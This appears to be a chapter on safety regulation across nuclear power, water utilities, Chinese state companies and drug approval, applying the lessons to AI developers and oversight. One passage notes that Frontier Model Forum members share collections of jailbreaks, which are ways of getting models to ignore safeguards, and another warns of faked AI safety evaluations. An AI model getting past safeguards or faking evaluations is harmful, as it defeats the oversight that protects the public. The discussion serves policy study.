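American power companies lost much of their protection from competition in the late 1990s, when many states opened their electricity markets. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) reports that regulated utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers, which sold their electricity at market prices.

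The sales gave owners one incentive to take safety risks and another to avoid them. Taylor and Wolak worried that an owner might keep a reactor running despite a safety problem when prices spiked. Running a reactor cost about $15 per megawatt-hour, and wholesale prices averaged $50 to $60, but in Texas in the summer of 2011 they reached $3,000. At that price a 1,000-megawatt reactor makes about $3 million an hour. But even at normal prices the same reactor makes close to $1 million a day, and an owner who lets it deteriorate until the NRC closes it for months loses all of that. A regulated utility could often pass much of the cost on to its customers.

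Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used a method called difference-in-differences to test which incentive was stronger. Suppose the reactors that were sold went from ten incidents a year to six. The sales may not have caused the whole improvement, because all reactors were getting safer. If the reactors that utilities kept went from ten incidents to eight, the method subtracts that drop of two and attributes the other two to the sales. It assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the sales.

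Hausman found that safety improved at reactors after they were sold. They had fewer unplanned events, fires and serious enforcement actions by the NRC, and their workers received less radiation. The safety estimates were noisy because such events are rare. The reactors also generated more electricity.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined unplanned emergency shutdowns, the main measure. After correcting what they considered data and method problems, they found a much smaller and less significant effect. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. Hausman (2019) replied in the same journal issue, in *Comment*. An improvement that depends so heavily on two years is weak evidence that competition makes reactors safer. But neither side found that the sales made reactors more dangerous,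 which many people had feared.

None of this directly measures the risk of a catastrophe. Economists can count shutdowns and fires, but they have to assume that plants with fewer of them are less likely to melt down. That assumption is reasonable but imperfect, because an owner who put off a necessary shutdown would also have a better record for a while. Davis-Besse was generating electricity normally while its reactor lid corroded.

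Hausman also stresses that the result depends on a strict regulator. In her account, owners looked after their plants because the NRC could close unsafe ones, which would cost them their profits. Without that threat, the price spikes that worried Taylor and Wolak would matter much more. She adds that an owner about to close a plant permanently might skip repairs, since it would have no future profits to protect.

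The sales also coincided with a wave of mergers. The number of companies operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to about 25 by 2012, as specialists who ran many reactors replaced utilities that ran one or two, so any improvement could have come from concentration rather than competition. The new owners stayed in INPO, so established peer regulation can survive a move to competitive markets. It helped that the insurer required membership and that a reactor owner selling into a large electricity market loses almost nothing when another reactor runs well.

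### Which of these conditions AI developers meet

| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident threatens the others | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Few members | Yes | No, about 180 | Yes in the US, no in China |
| Helping a rival costs little | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Companies inspect each other | Yes | No | No |
| An insurer or regulator acts on the results | Yes | No | No |

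The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading American developers founded in 2023, is the closest thing AI has to INPO. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is on the list.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at designing biological weapons. The flaws include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve tests or defences, and the forum's lawyers designed the rules to comply with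 antitrust law. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the forum's progress report from February 2026, says that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. The forum says this has led to concrete improvements but doesn't describe them.

This covers part of what INPO does, namely spreading lessons. The forum doesn't send engineers from one developer to inspect another, and it doesn't grade anyone. Some developers have let in outside assessors, but each negotiated its own terms.

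AI companies would find it much harder than power companies to accept inspections by rivals. An engineer visiting another company's power plant learns how to run a plant better, but an OpenAI engineer inside Anthropic would see methods worth billions of dollars. Even when companies only share warnings about dangerous capabilities, rivals learn how capable a model is, which is the drawback discussed earlier with the race model.

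AI companies do cooperate against a common opponent. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the forum to stop Chinese competitors from extracting results from their models. Sharing this information protects the companies' businesses as well as the public, so it is weak evidence that they would discipline each other.

The shared threat is also weaker. A disaster caused by one developer would probably bring tougher rules for all of them, but as more of the economy comes to depend on AI, a government will find it harder to shut the industry down. The developers' position will then be more like the banks' than the nuclear companies'.

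The forum also advises governments not to let voluntary sharing trigger a duty to report to regulators, because companies would then share less. INPO's early reports became franker once fewer people could read them, which supports this advice. But INPO did tell the NRC about serious problems at particular plants, and King and Lenox count two cases in which it handed over its own assessment. A similar body for AI could keep ordinary findings private and pass the worst ones to a regulator.

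A government could supply some of the missing conditions. The oil-spill commission pointed out that the federal government controls access to offshore oil and could require drillers to join a safety institute. It also warned against putting such an institute under the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, but the oil companies set up their Center for Offshore Safety there anyway. For AI, officials could buy only from developers that accept inspections by their peers, and could insist that the inspecting body does no lobbying. This would be state direction through procurement, but people who build such systems would still make the technical judgments.

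Merging a country's AI developers into one national project would leave it without domestic peers to check its safety. A state monopoly can still find peers abroad, as France's EDF did through the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which reactor operators founded in 1989 after Chernobyl. EDF could welcome foreign engineers because reactors in other countries threatened it only if they had an accident. A national AI project would have to invite inspectors from the countries it was trying to beat, or from allies with little experience building frontier models.

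## How well governments check companies they own or favour

A national AI project without domestic peers would have to rely on government inspectors, who would be checking another part of their own government. Governments already inspect power plants, waterworks and vaccine factories that they own or favour. Even without corruption, the usual penalties tend to work less well on these operators.

### Why a fine may not move a public body

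Economists usually assume that a company obeys a rule when obeying costs less than the penalty it expects for breaking it. Konisky and Teodoro apply this reasoning to public bodies in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), and argue that these bodies face different costs from private companies even when the rule and the equipment are identical.

Public bodies find it harder than private companies to obey regulations, and they lose less by breaking them. A private water company that needs a new treatment system can ask the state's price commission to let it charge more, while the manager of a city waterworks has to persuade politicians, who answer to voters, to raise water bills. A public body that breaks the rules has no share price to lose, its customers usually can't go elsewhere, and the public pays its fines. A regulator can also threaten to take away a private company's licence,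 since another company can take its place, but Konisky and Teodoro point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly threaten to shut down the Navy.

A violation does the same harm whoever commits it, but punishing a public body is harder for a regulator because the body's political allies may get the punishment overturned. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, resisted the Endangered Species Act so that it could finish the Tellico Dam. It lost in court, and Congress then gave it an exemption. Konisky and Teodoro therefore expect public bodies to break rules more often than similar private companies, and regulators to punish them less.

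They tested this on two American laws. For the Clean Air Act, they used records from 2000 to 2011 for 3,102 power plants, about 11 percent of them public, and 1,009 hospitals, about 18 percent of them public. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 for 4,277 water utilities, 89 percent of them public. They allowed for differences in size, past violations, state, and the wealth of the surrounding county.

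| Kind of violation | Average | Extra at public operators |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant or hospital breaking air rules in a given year | 11% | 1 percentage point |
| Power plant or hospital with a high-priority air violation | 5% | 1 percentage point |
| Health violations per water utility per year | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Monitoring violations per water utility per year | 0.69 | 0.18 |

The differences in compliance between public and private facilities are small. An Indiana University press release, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, reported that public power plants and hospitals were 20 percent more likely to commit high-priority violations. That is correct, but it means about six in a hundred each year instead of five. A public water utility commits one more health violation than a private one every 50 years. When Konisky and Teodoro included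 every kind of site that reports to the EPA, the gap in air violations was too small to distinguish from chance.

The difference in punishment is also smaller than the theory suggests. Regulators were about as likely to take some action against a public power plant or hospital as against a private one, but about a fifth less likely to fine it. Formal action against public water utilities was three percentage points less common, a difference that could be due to chance. Konisky and Teodoro think this result still counts because their data include nearly every recorded violation, but a complete record can also contain coincidences. Fining public facilities less often may be sensible, since a fine on a public hospital takes money from patient care, while an order to repair its boiler doesn't.

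The largest gap is in monitoring violations, which are failures to test the water or report the results on time. Difficulty raising money can't explain much of this gap, because collecting a sample is cheap. Weak punishment or ordinary bad management might explain it. Sorensen Montoya (2024), in *Privatization and Quality*, also mentions that a utility might deliberately skip a test to avoid finding a health violation, which would cost far more to fix.

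Other studies of American water systems have conflicting results. Fu, Liu and Swallow's *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (2020) found that public systems had more health violations but fewer monitoring violations than private ones. Wallsten and Kosec's *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition* (2006) covered every American community water system from 1997 to 2003 and found that ownership generally made no difference. It also found that systems broke fewer rules where consumers or regulators could compare them with others.

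Sorensen Montoya had a better design than these, because she followed city water systems in four states that were sold to private companies, so the owner changed while the drinking-water law stayed the same. Compared with similar systems that remained public, the ones sold had 1.4 fewer violations, and an index of regulated contaminants fell by 20 percent. The average system in her data had only 1.17 violations, so the ones sold had probably been in poor shape before the sale. Private systems also seem to charge more. But *Can Private Water Companies Deliver Quality?* describes unfinished research that used a similar method and found that compliance fell after privatisation. Konisky warned against reading his results as a simple argument for selling public utilities. Ownership probably has a modest effect on compliance where an outside agency applies the same law to everyone.

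### When the company outranks its regulator

China's environmental regulators often lack that kind of authority over state companies. *Central Protectionism in China* (Eaton and Kostka, 2017) collects 2,370 reports from 2004 to 2016 of centrally owned companies breaking environmental rules. Six power and oil companies accounted for 62 percent of them. The paper has no matching count for private companies, and earlier research mostly blamed small private polluters, so the total doesn't prove that state companies behave worse.

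The interviews are more useful, because they show how enforcement breaks down. In one district of Shanxi, local officials had to meet an energy-saving target and turned to the two biggest energy consumers, both subsidiaries of the state-owned grid company. The officials asked the city, then the province, then the company's headquarters in Beijing for help, without success. They also worried that the company might cut the district's electricity if they pushed too hard.

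In 2010, the heads of 54 of the roughly 120 companies owned by China's central government held ministerial rank. The Communist Party and the agency that holds the state's shares reviewed these managers every year, mainly on profit and growth, and the environment ministry had no part in the reviews. A Chinese scholar of regulation compared regulators to a cat chasing a mouse when "the mouse is bigger than the cat". In November 2013 a leaking pipeline belonging to Sinopec, the state oil company, exploded in the city of Qingdao and killed 62 people. Ten days later Sinopec received an award for green and low-carbon development. Environmental officials have since found ways around their low rank, such as naming polluters online, suing them and passing cases to more senior officials.

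### Companies run by former officials

A private company can get similar protection by hiring former officials. Fisman and Wang studied companies listed on China's stock markets from 2008 to 2013, in dangerous industries such as mining, chemicals and construction. They called a company connected if one of its top executives had been a mayor or deputy mayor of the city where it was based, or a more senior official. Connected companies had 8.4 workplace deaths a year per 100,000 employees, and the others had 2.4.

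Connected companies were larger, and the state held more of their shares. After allowing for these differences, and for industry and province, Fisman and Wang still found a gap of about 0.05, which makes the death rate at connected companies roughly three times that of the others. They then compared the same companies before and after a former official joined or left, and the gap was again about 0.05. These companies had a death rate of 0.039 when no former official was in charge, so the rate more than doubled when there was one.

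Companies that hired former officials were more profitable than others, which suggests the officials weren't bad managers. Their shares also fell about 8 percent further than other companies' in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident. If the companies had hired former officials for protection because they were already planning something risky, investors should have worried less about their accidents than about accidents elsewhere. Connected companies seem unlikely to report deaths more honestly than others, and the gap was just as wide for accidents that killed three or more people, which are hard to hide. Other explanations remain possible, and Fisman and Wang caution that their data can't prove cause.

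The study's best clue to the mechanism is the record of inspections. In years without a death, none of the connected companies had a publicly reported major safety violation, while 4.6 percent of similar unconnected companies did. The numbers are small enough that this difference could be chance. In years with a death, the rate was 16 percent for both groups. Connections seem to have kept inspectors away only until somebody died.

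The effect of connections also depended on inspectors' incentives. After a province made officials' promotion depend on meeting safety targets, the death rate fell by 86 percent at connected companies and 30 percent at the others, and the gap between them almost disappeared. Some of the reported decline may not have been real, as with the death ceilings, because local safety officials supplied part of the data. Connected companies appear to have used their influence to avoid pollution fines instead. In provinces with the new promotion rules, they were about 15 percentage points less likely than other companies to be fined, while elsewhere the gap was close to zero.

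### The price of an approval

A drug regulator has much more power over a company than a mine inspector does, because nobody can legally sell a new medicine until an official approves it. That power also gives companies a reason to bribe the official. Zheng Xiaoyu ran China's drug regulator from 1998 to 2005. In that time the agency took over the provinces' power to approve medicines and had to decide which of the thousands already on sale could stay on the market. Some companies kept their approvals by submitting false documents, and six of the medicines turned out to be fake. A court found that Zheng had taken 6.49 million yuan (about $850,000) in bribes from eight companies. The government executed him in July 2007.

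Centralising supervision probably saved lives in the coal mines, where provincial officials had shared in the mines' revenue. It worked badly here because it gave a few officials in Beijing the sole right to grant something very valuable, and almost nobody outside the agency could see how they decided.

Companies continued to submit dishonest applications after Zheng's execution. On 22 July 2015 the regulator, by then called the China Food and Drug Administration (CFDA), gave companies with 1,622 pending applications about a month to recheck their clinical trial data. According to Shanghai Daily's *30 new drugs rejected on falsified data*, companies withdrew 1,193 of the 1,429 applications that needed trials, or 83 percent. BioWorld's *CFDA continues reforms, cracks down on dubious drug approval applications* reported that the agency had approved only 17 by the end of June 2016.

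Some newspapers took the withdrawals for proof of fraud. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Over 1,000 Chinese NDAs rejected* (2016) reported that 81 percent of the applications contained fraudulent data, and the regulator called such reports "not fact based". The regulator had a point. Companies could fix an application and submit it again, as The Pharma Letter's *China FDA official views new drug clinical trial data verification* (2016) explains, so a company with missing records had good reason to withdraw too. Withdrawing was also safe. In a later round of checks, CFDI's *CFDA issues the Announcement of the Registration Application of Self-examination and Inspection* (2017) promised that companies that withdrew before an inspection would have their names published but would not face investigation. (CFDI is the regulator's inspection centre.)

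The applications that companies did not withdraw give a better indication of fraud. By the end of September 2016, inspectors had checked 117 of them and rejected 30, about a quarter, although the companies with the worst data had presumably already dropped out. CFDI's *Inspection Report for Drug Clinical Trial Data* (2016) describes what they found. Some laboratories were supposed to compare a generic with the original medicine but had tested the generic against itself, and so found the two equivalent. One hospital employee had signed temperature records for months before starting work there. One laboratory had finished its analysis in 2010 on a machine that the factory did not certify until March 2011. Other laboratories had changed the clocks on their computers.

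The recheck led companies to withdraw more than a thousand drug applications within a year, a speed few regulators could match. But the agency had been receiving this kind of data for years, and it started checking properly when its superiors put pressure on it. Ropes & Gray's *China FDA Solicits Comments on Resolving the Backlog of Drug Applications* (2015) notes that China's cabinet had criticised the agency that summer for reviewing applications too slowly. The recheck was the agency's first response, and it took the withdrawn applications out of the queue.

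AI developers run most of the safety evaluations on their own models, as drug companies run most of their own trials. A regulator that reads only the final report will miss a faked evaluation, just as it would miss a trial that compared a generic drug with itself instead of the brand-name drug. To catch this, it would need the raw test records and someone who can repeat the test.

### Vaccines and cheap generics

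In July 2018 Chinese inspectors announced that Changchun Changsheng, a private company and one of the country's biggest makers of rabies vaccine, had forged its production records. They had arrived unannounced after a tip, reportedly from inside the company. Investigators later found that the company had been mixing batches and falsifying dates since 2014. Also in 2014, the World Health Organization judged for the second time that China's vaccine regulation met international standards. Such assessments examine the regulator's procedures, which can be sound even when a factory gives inspectors false records.

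Days later, people learned that the company had also sold more than 250,000 doses of a weak vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Provincial regulators had known about the problem since the previous autumn and fined the company 3.4 million yuan, when it earned more than 500 million yuan a year. After a public outcry, the authorities fined it 9.1 billion yuan over the rabies vaccine, arrested its chairwoman and punished dozens of officials. The company went bankrupt in 2019.

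The state-owned Wuhan Institute of Biological Products had sold about 400,000 weak doses of the same combined vaccine. It stayed in business and later made one of China's COVID-19 vaccines. This isn't clear evidence of the favouritism that Konisky and Teodoro predict, because the private company's enormous fine was for forged rabies records, and nobody accused the institute of forgery. The weak doses are a fairer comparison, and both companies sold them.

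China passed a separate vaccine law in June 2019. It requires electronic records that trace every dose, makes manufacturers carry liability insurance, and allows fines of up to 50 times the value of fake vaccines. It also encourages manufacturers to operate on a larger scale, so the industry may become more concentrated, which would make factories easier to inspect but harder to close.

The government is also the main buyer of generics. Since 2018 it has run national auctions in which companies offer low prices in return for a guaranteed share of sales to public hospitals. In the tenth round, in December 2024, prices fell by about 70 percent on average, and one company offered aspirin for less than half a US cent a tablet. The next month, the head of surgery at a leading Shanghai hospital complained publicly of blood-pressure drugs that did not lower blood pressure and anaesthetics that did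 not put patients to sleep.

Officials from the drug regulator and the health-insurance agency, which runs the auctions, went to Shanghai to hear the complaints. They concluded that most of the complaints rested on hearsay and personal impressions. They may well be right, since one surgeon's experience is weak evidence about a drug that millions of people take. The insurance agency also cited hospital studies that found the generics worked as well as the original brands. But in the same month, members of the public noticed that the regulator had published identical test results for products from different companies. The regulator apologised and blamed editing errors.

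The insurance agency had an obvious interest in defending auctions that saved it a lot of money, and outsiders couldn't repeat the tests that would have settled the matter. For the next round, in 2025, it put less weight on the lowest price and required bidders to have a clean manufacturing record for two years, which suggests it took the complaints more seriously than it had in its first answer.

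### Thalidomide and Ranbaxy

Private companies under no state direction have caused worse disasters. Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, when West German law did not require an official to judge whether a new medicine was safe. Other companies sold it in more than 40 countries. Women who took it early in pregnancy gave birth to around 10,000 babies with severe defects, often shortened or missing limbs.

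In the United States, a company needed clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug, but it could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960, and the file went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier. She thought the evidence of safety was poor, and whenever the company sent more, she declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The company contacted her and her superiors about 50 times to complain or to press for a decision. She was still asking questions in November 1961, when Grünenthal took the drug off the German market.

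Frances Kelsey's superiors at the FDA let her keep refusing to approve thalidomide, and Richardson-Merrell, the company applying to sell it, had no power over her job. But the company had already given American doctors more than two million tablets for what it called research, and at least 17 affected babies were born in the country. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that their medicines worked.

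East Germany's state owned the drug industry, but its committee of medical experts also refused to approve thalidomide. So a government that owns an industry can still have a careful regulator, at least when the product comes from a foreign company. The case would have been a harder test if an East German factory had developed the drug and the economic plan had depended on exporting it.

The FDA later missed a large fraud in the generic drug industry, where many private companies compete. In 2004 Dinesh Thakur, a manager at Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug maker, checked the company's test data at his boss's request. He found invented or altered results for more than 200 products in over 40 countries. His boss took the findings to the directors, who did little, and both men left the company. In August 2005 Thakur wrote to the FDA under a false name.

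The agency inspected a Ranbaxy plant within months but did not block imports until September 2008, when it stopped 30 of the company's medicines. In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company paid $500 million. Thakur received about $48 million of that under American whistleblower law.

The FDA was independent of Ranbaxy, but it relied on the company's own data and usually announced foreign inspections in advance. Government auditors estimated at the time that the agency would need more than 13 years to visit every foreign drug factory once. Ranbaxy's competitors would have gained from exposing it, but drug applications are confidential, so they could not see the false results. The Chinese regulator's recheck was much faster than the American case against Ranbaxy, though the Americans had to prove their case in court.

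The FDA also exempted Ranbaxy's capsules of ganciclovir, an antiviral medicine, from its import ban because no other company supplied them to the United States. Konisky and Teodoro expect a regulator to go easy on a public body that provides an essential service. Ranbaxy got the same treatment even though it was a private company.

### Ownership or independence

State ownership and a regulator that lacks independence usually occur together, because a government that owns a company normally appoints the people who inspect it. This makes it hard to tell which does more harm. The most useful evidence comes from cases in which only one of them changed.

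The state owned China's large coal mines throughout the 1990s, but many more miners died while the provinces supervised them. When American water systems and nuclear reactors changed owners but kept the same regulators, the effects on safety were mixed or hard to detect. In Fisman and Wang's study, controlling for state shareholding did not change the results, while changing regulators' incentives almost closed the gap. Each of these comparisons has weaknesses, but they all suggest that the regulator matters more than the owner.

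Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, studied the fees that new European phone companies paid to connect to the old national networks. Regulators set these fees, which were higher where the government owned more of the old company, so regulators seem to have favoured it. Rules that protected the regulator from the government weakened this effect. This is evidence about prices and not safety, but it suggests that state ownership gives a government a reason to pressure the regulator, and that independence makes this harder to do.

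To separate the effect of state ownership from the effect of who inspectors answer to, a country would need state-owned and private companies that do the same work. It would randomly assign some of each to inspectors who answer to the government department that owns or promotes the industry, and the rest to inspectors who don't. No country appears to have done this, but economists tested part of it in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit, much as Chinese provinces did with accidental deaths. The economists assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Whether the same change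 would work as well on state-owned factories is still untested.

If Washington took stakes in AI developers, its model testers would work for a government that gains when the developers' shares rise. A stake of five percent might give officials little reason to interfere with testing, and a law could protect the testers as European laws protected the telephone regulators. A single national project would be harder to check, because the government would depend on it and have no other developer to turn to, so a threat to shut it down would hardly be believable.

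## How warnings reach people who can act

The FDA learned of Ranbaxy's false data from a manager who had left the company, and Chinese vaccine inspectors reportedly acted on a tip from inside the factory. Even independent regulators often depend on insiders. An insider may fear punishment, or may have to report to a superior who approved the dangerous practice and would share the blame. Secrecy may keep the warning from people who run the same equipment elsewhere. If nobody inside acts, the worker needs somewhere else to take the warning, such as a regulator, a newspaper or a rival employer. Warnings in the Soviet nuclear industry failed at nearly all of these points.

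### Leningrad and Chernobyl

On 30 November 1975, part of the core melted at Unit 1 of the Leningrad nuclear plant, and radioactive material escaped. The reactor was the first of a Soviet design called the RBMK, which the state was building in series. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. But the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the plant, set up a commission that suspected the design. In May 1976 the commission recommended more work on the emergency shutdown system, and the country's leading atomic institute wanted an additional, faster one. The RBMK reactors still had no faster system ten years later.

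The fullest official account of what happened to these warnings is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7. An advisory group to the agency wrote it and attached the findings of a Soviet commission. Operators of other RBMK plants, including Chernobyl, never learned the real cause of the Leningrad accident. Such secrecy was normal in the industry. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, a blog post, reproduces an account of at least thirteen serious accidents at Soviet power reactors before Chernobyl, all of which the state hid even from the industry's managers.

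The design had two dangerous features. First, water in the reactor absorbed neutrons and slowed the chain reaction, so when the water boiled, the reaction could speed up and boil more of it. Second, the control rods, which operators lowered to slow the reaction, had graphite attached below the part that absorbed neutrons. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. If the rod then dropped, the graphite pushed out that water. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. With nearly all of them withdrawn, an emergency shutdown could increase the power for several seconds.

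After the Leningrad accident, the authorities added a rule that operators must shut the reactor down if the equivalent of fewer than 15 control rods remained in the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the rule was for keeping the power even across the core. Nobody had told them that below the limit the shutdown system could raise the reactor's power instead of cutting it. Operators also had no gauge for the number, and their computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it. On 25 April 1986, the day before the disaster, they ran Chernobyl's Unit 4 at or below the limit for more than six hours.

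By then the designers had known of the fault in the rods for years. In 1977 the chief designer proposed a partial remedy, but most units never received it. In late 1983 engineers measured the fault's effect during start-up tests at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl's Unit 4. The chief designer then informed all the RBMK plants and promised to limit how many rods operators could withdraw fully, but never set the limit. Many people apparently thought the conditions that made the fault dangerous would never occur.

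The 1983 warning was passed on, but it failed because the only people who could correct the design were those who had produced it. The Soviet regulator had approved the RBMK reactor although its design broke many of the country's own safety rules, and the regulator could not resist pressure for more electricity.

On the night of 26 April, the operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps. The reactor's power had fallen far below the planned level, and they had withdrawn almost all the control rods to keep it running. When they began an emergency shutdown, the power surged and the reactor exploded. The IAEA's advisers think the rods were probably decisive, though they are not certain what started the surge. Less than a month and a half later, the authorities announced the main changes needed to make the other RBMKs safer. The Soviet commission took this speed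 as confirmation that the designers had already known the dangers and the remedies.

When Soviet delegates met foreign experts in Vienna that August, they still blamed the operators and didn't mention the fault in the rods. The advisory group accepted their explanation in its first report. So did many Western nuclear professionals, according to Nuclear Engineering International. These professionals also emphasised how much the RBMK differed from their own reactors, which was true but also convenient for them. Soviet experts didn't publicly acknowledge the fault until 1987.

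People still disagree about how to divide the blame for Chernobyl. INSAG-7 moved much of it to the designers but still severely criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot. Dyatlov, whom a Soviet court had sent to prison over the accident, disputed parts of the revised account. The historian Serhii Plokhy traces the disaster to the Soviet political system as well as the nuclear industry. Another historian, Sonja Schmid, examines why operator error, bad design and bad management each persuaded different people as explanations, and does not choose between them.

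Secrecy's role is easier to judge. The operators might have run the test badly whatever they knew, but if they had been told that the emergency button could blow up the reactor, they would have had a very good reason to respect the 15-rod rule.

Although the state owned the whole Soviet nuclear industry, it was split between ministries and did not learn from its mistakes as a single organisation. The Leningrad plant belonged to the secretive ministry that also made nuclear weapons, while Chernobyl belonged to the Ministry of Power. The French state utility EDF did better when it checked all its reactors after finding a crack in one at Bugey.

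### French local commissions

France also lets outsiders monitor its state-owned operator. Since 2006 the law has required every *département* (a unit of local government) with a nuclear plant to fund a local commission. Elected officials hold at least half the seats, and the rest go to environmental groups, the plant's unions and local experts. The commissions can't punish anyone, but they meet the plant's managers two or three times a year, receive a list of safety incidents and usually invite the press. Richer commissions hire independent experts, for example to measure radioactivity in streams.

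Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, asked whether better-funded commissions changed how plants behaved. Managers must report significant incidents, most of them minor, to the national regulator, but reporting can lead to expensive repairs and might count against a manager inside the company. The study covers 50 of the country's 58 reactors between 2008 and 2015, when commissions' annual budgets ranged from about €4,000 to €198,000.

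Simply comparing budgets and reports would be misleading, because a commission may get more money when people distrust its plant. Bizet and colleagues therefore used errors in local governments' revenue forecasts. When a *département* collected more revenue than it had expected, its commission tended to get a larger budget two years later, for reasons unrelated to the reactor.

An extra €1,000 a year led to about 0.13 more reported incidents per reactor, a 1 percent increase on the average of about 13. (Elsewhere the paper gives €2,000 for the same effect.) More reports could mean that a plant had become more dangerous, so the paper also examines automatic shutdowns, which managers can't hide because the electricity stops. Neither shutdowns nor the reactors' reliability changed significantly. Most likely, managers reported incidents they would previously have missed or kept quiet.

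The main estimate barely meets the loosest common standard of statistical significance, and it disappears or reverses under some other measures of the budget. But Bizet, Bonev and Leveque (2020), in *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, reached the same conclusion using records going back to 1978. Commissions made managers follow the reporting rules better but had little or no direct effect on safety.

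The commissions seem to have worked by making it riskier to hide an incident while adding little risk to reporting one. China's death ceilings did the reverse, because officials were penalized for the number of deaths reported. The French state funded the commissions, though it could presumably have abolished them if they embarrassed its company. The study doesn't show how they would work without France's independent nuclear regulator and free press, or when managers had a strong reason to conceal a danger.

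### Taishan

News of a problem at China's Taishan nuclear plant, which has two French-designed reactors, came out through a foreign partner. The Chinese state-owned company CGN owns 51 percent of the plant, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China says nuclear plant operating safely after radiation report*, and EDF owns 30 percent. On 14 June 2021 CNN reported that EDF's subsidiary Framatome, which helped build the plant, had written to the US Department of Energy about an "imminent radiological threat". Framatome also accused the Chinese safety authority of raising the permitted radiation limits outside the plant to avoid closing it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US government assesses reported leak at Taishan nuclear power plant* (2021), which reproduces the CNN story.

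Hong Kong Free Press' *China says no abnormality in radiation levels around nuclear plant* (2021) reported the foreign ministry's response that radiation around the plant was normal. Two days after CNN's story, the Chinese regulator said that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods had damaged casings. It denied raising any radiation limit outside the plant. American officials didn't think the public was in serious danger, and they were probably right.

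Framatome reportedly wrote the letter because it needed American permission to share technology with a Chinese company under US trade restrictions, not to expose anybody. Someone then gave the letter to CNN. Even EDF, a part-owner of the plant, had to ask for an extraordinary board meeting to get the plant's managers to present all the data, Nuclear Engineering International reported. In July EDF said it would have shut down such a reactor in France. CGN stopped the reactor about a week later and restarted it in August 2022.

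The Chinese regulator may already have been handling the problem sensibly, since reactors can often run safely with a few damaged rods. But without the letter, people nearby would probably have heard nothing until much later. A government that shares a project with foreign companies is subject to this kind of outside scrutiny even if it doesn't want it.

### OpenAI's exit terms

Private companies silence people too. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all the equity they had already earned, "likely worth millions of dollars" (Piper, quoted in Willison 2024).

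Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later founded the AI Futures Project, had left that spring without signing the non-disparagement agreement, although he expected to give up about 85 percent of his family's wealth by refusing. Most people would find that very hard, and the public had no way of knowing how many had signed. A government could hardly have silenced critics more effectively without making criticism a crime.

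Altman apologised and wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that he had not known about the provision, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents that allowed OpenAI to take equity back. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI had told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and had released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A contributor to the online discussion *OpenAI fallout* reasonably worried at the time that nobody could confirm that everyone had received the message, since those still bound couldn't say so.

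The reversal took days because a news outlet could publish the story and OpenAI was competing for staff who would read it. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to drop such agreements, set up anonymous channels for raising concerns, and let people go public if those channels failed.

### The resignations of 2026

Two years later, people were leaving AI companies much more publicly. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes his post: "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that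 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan.

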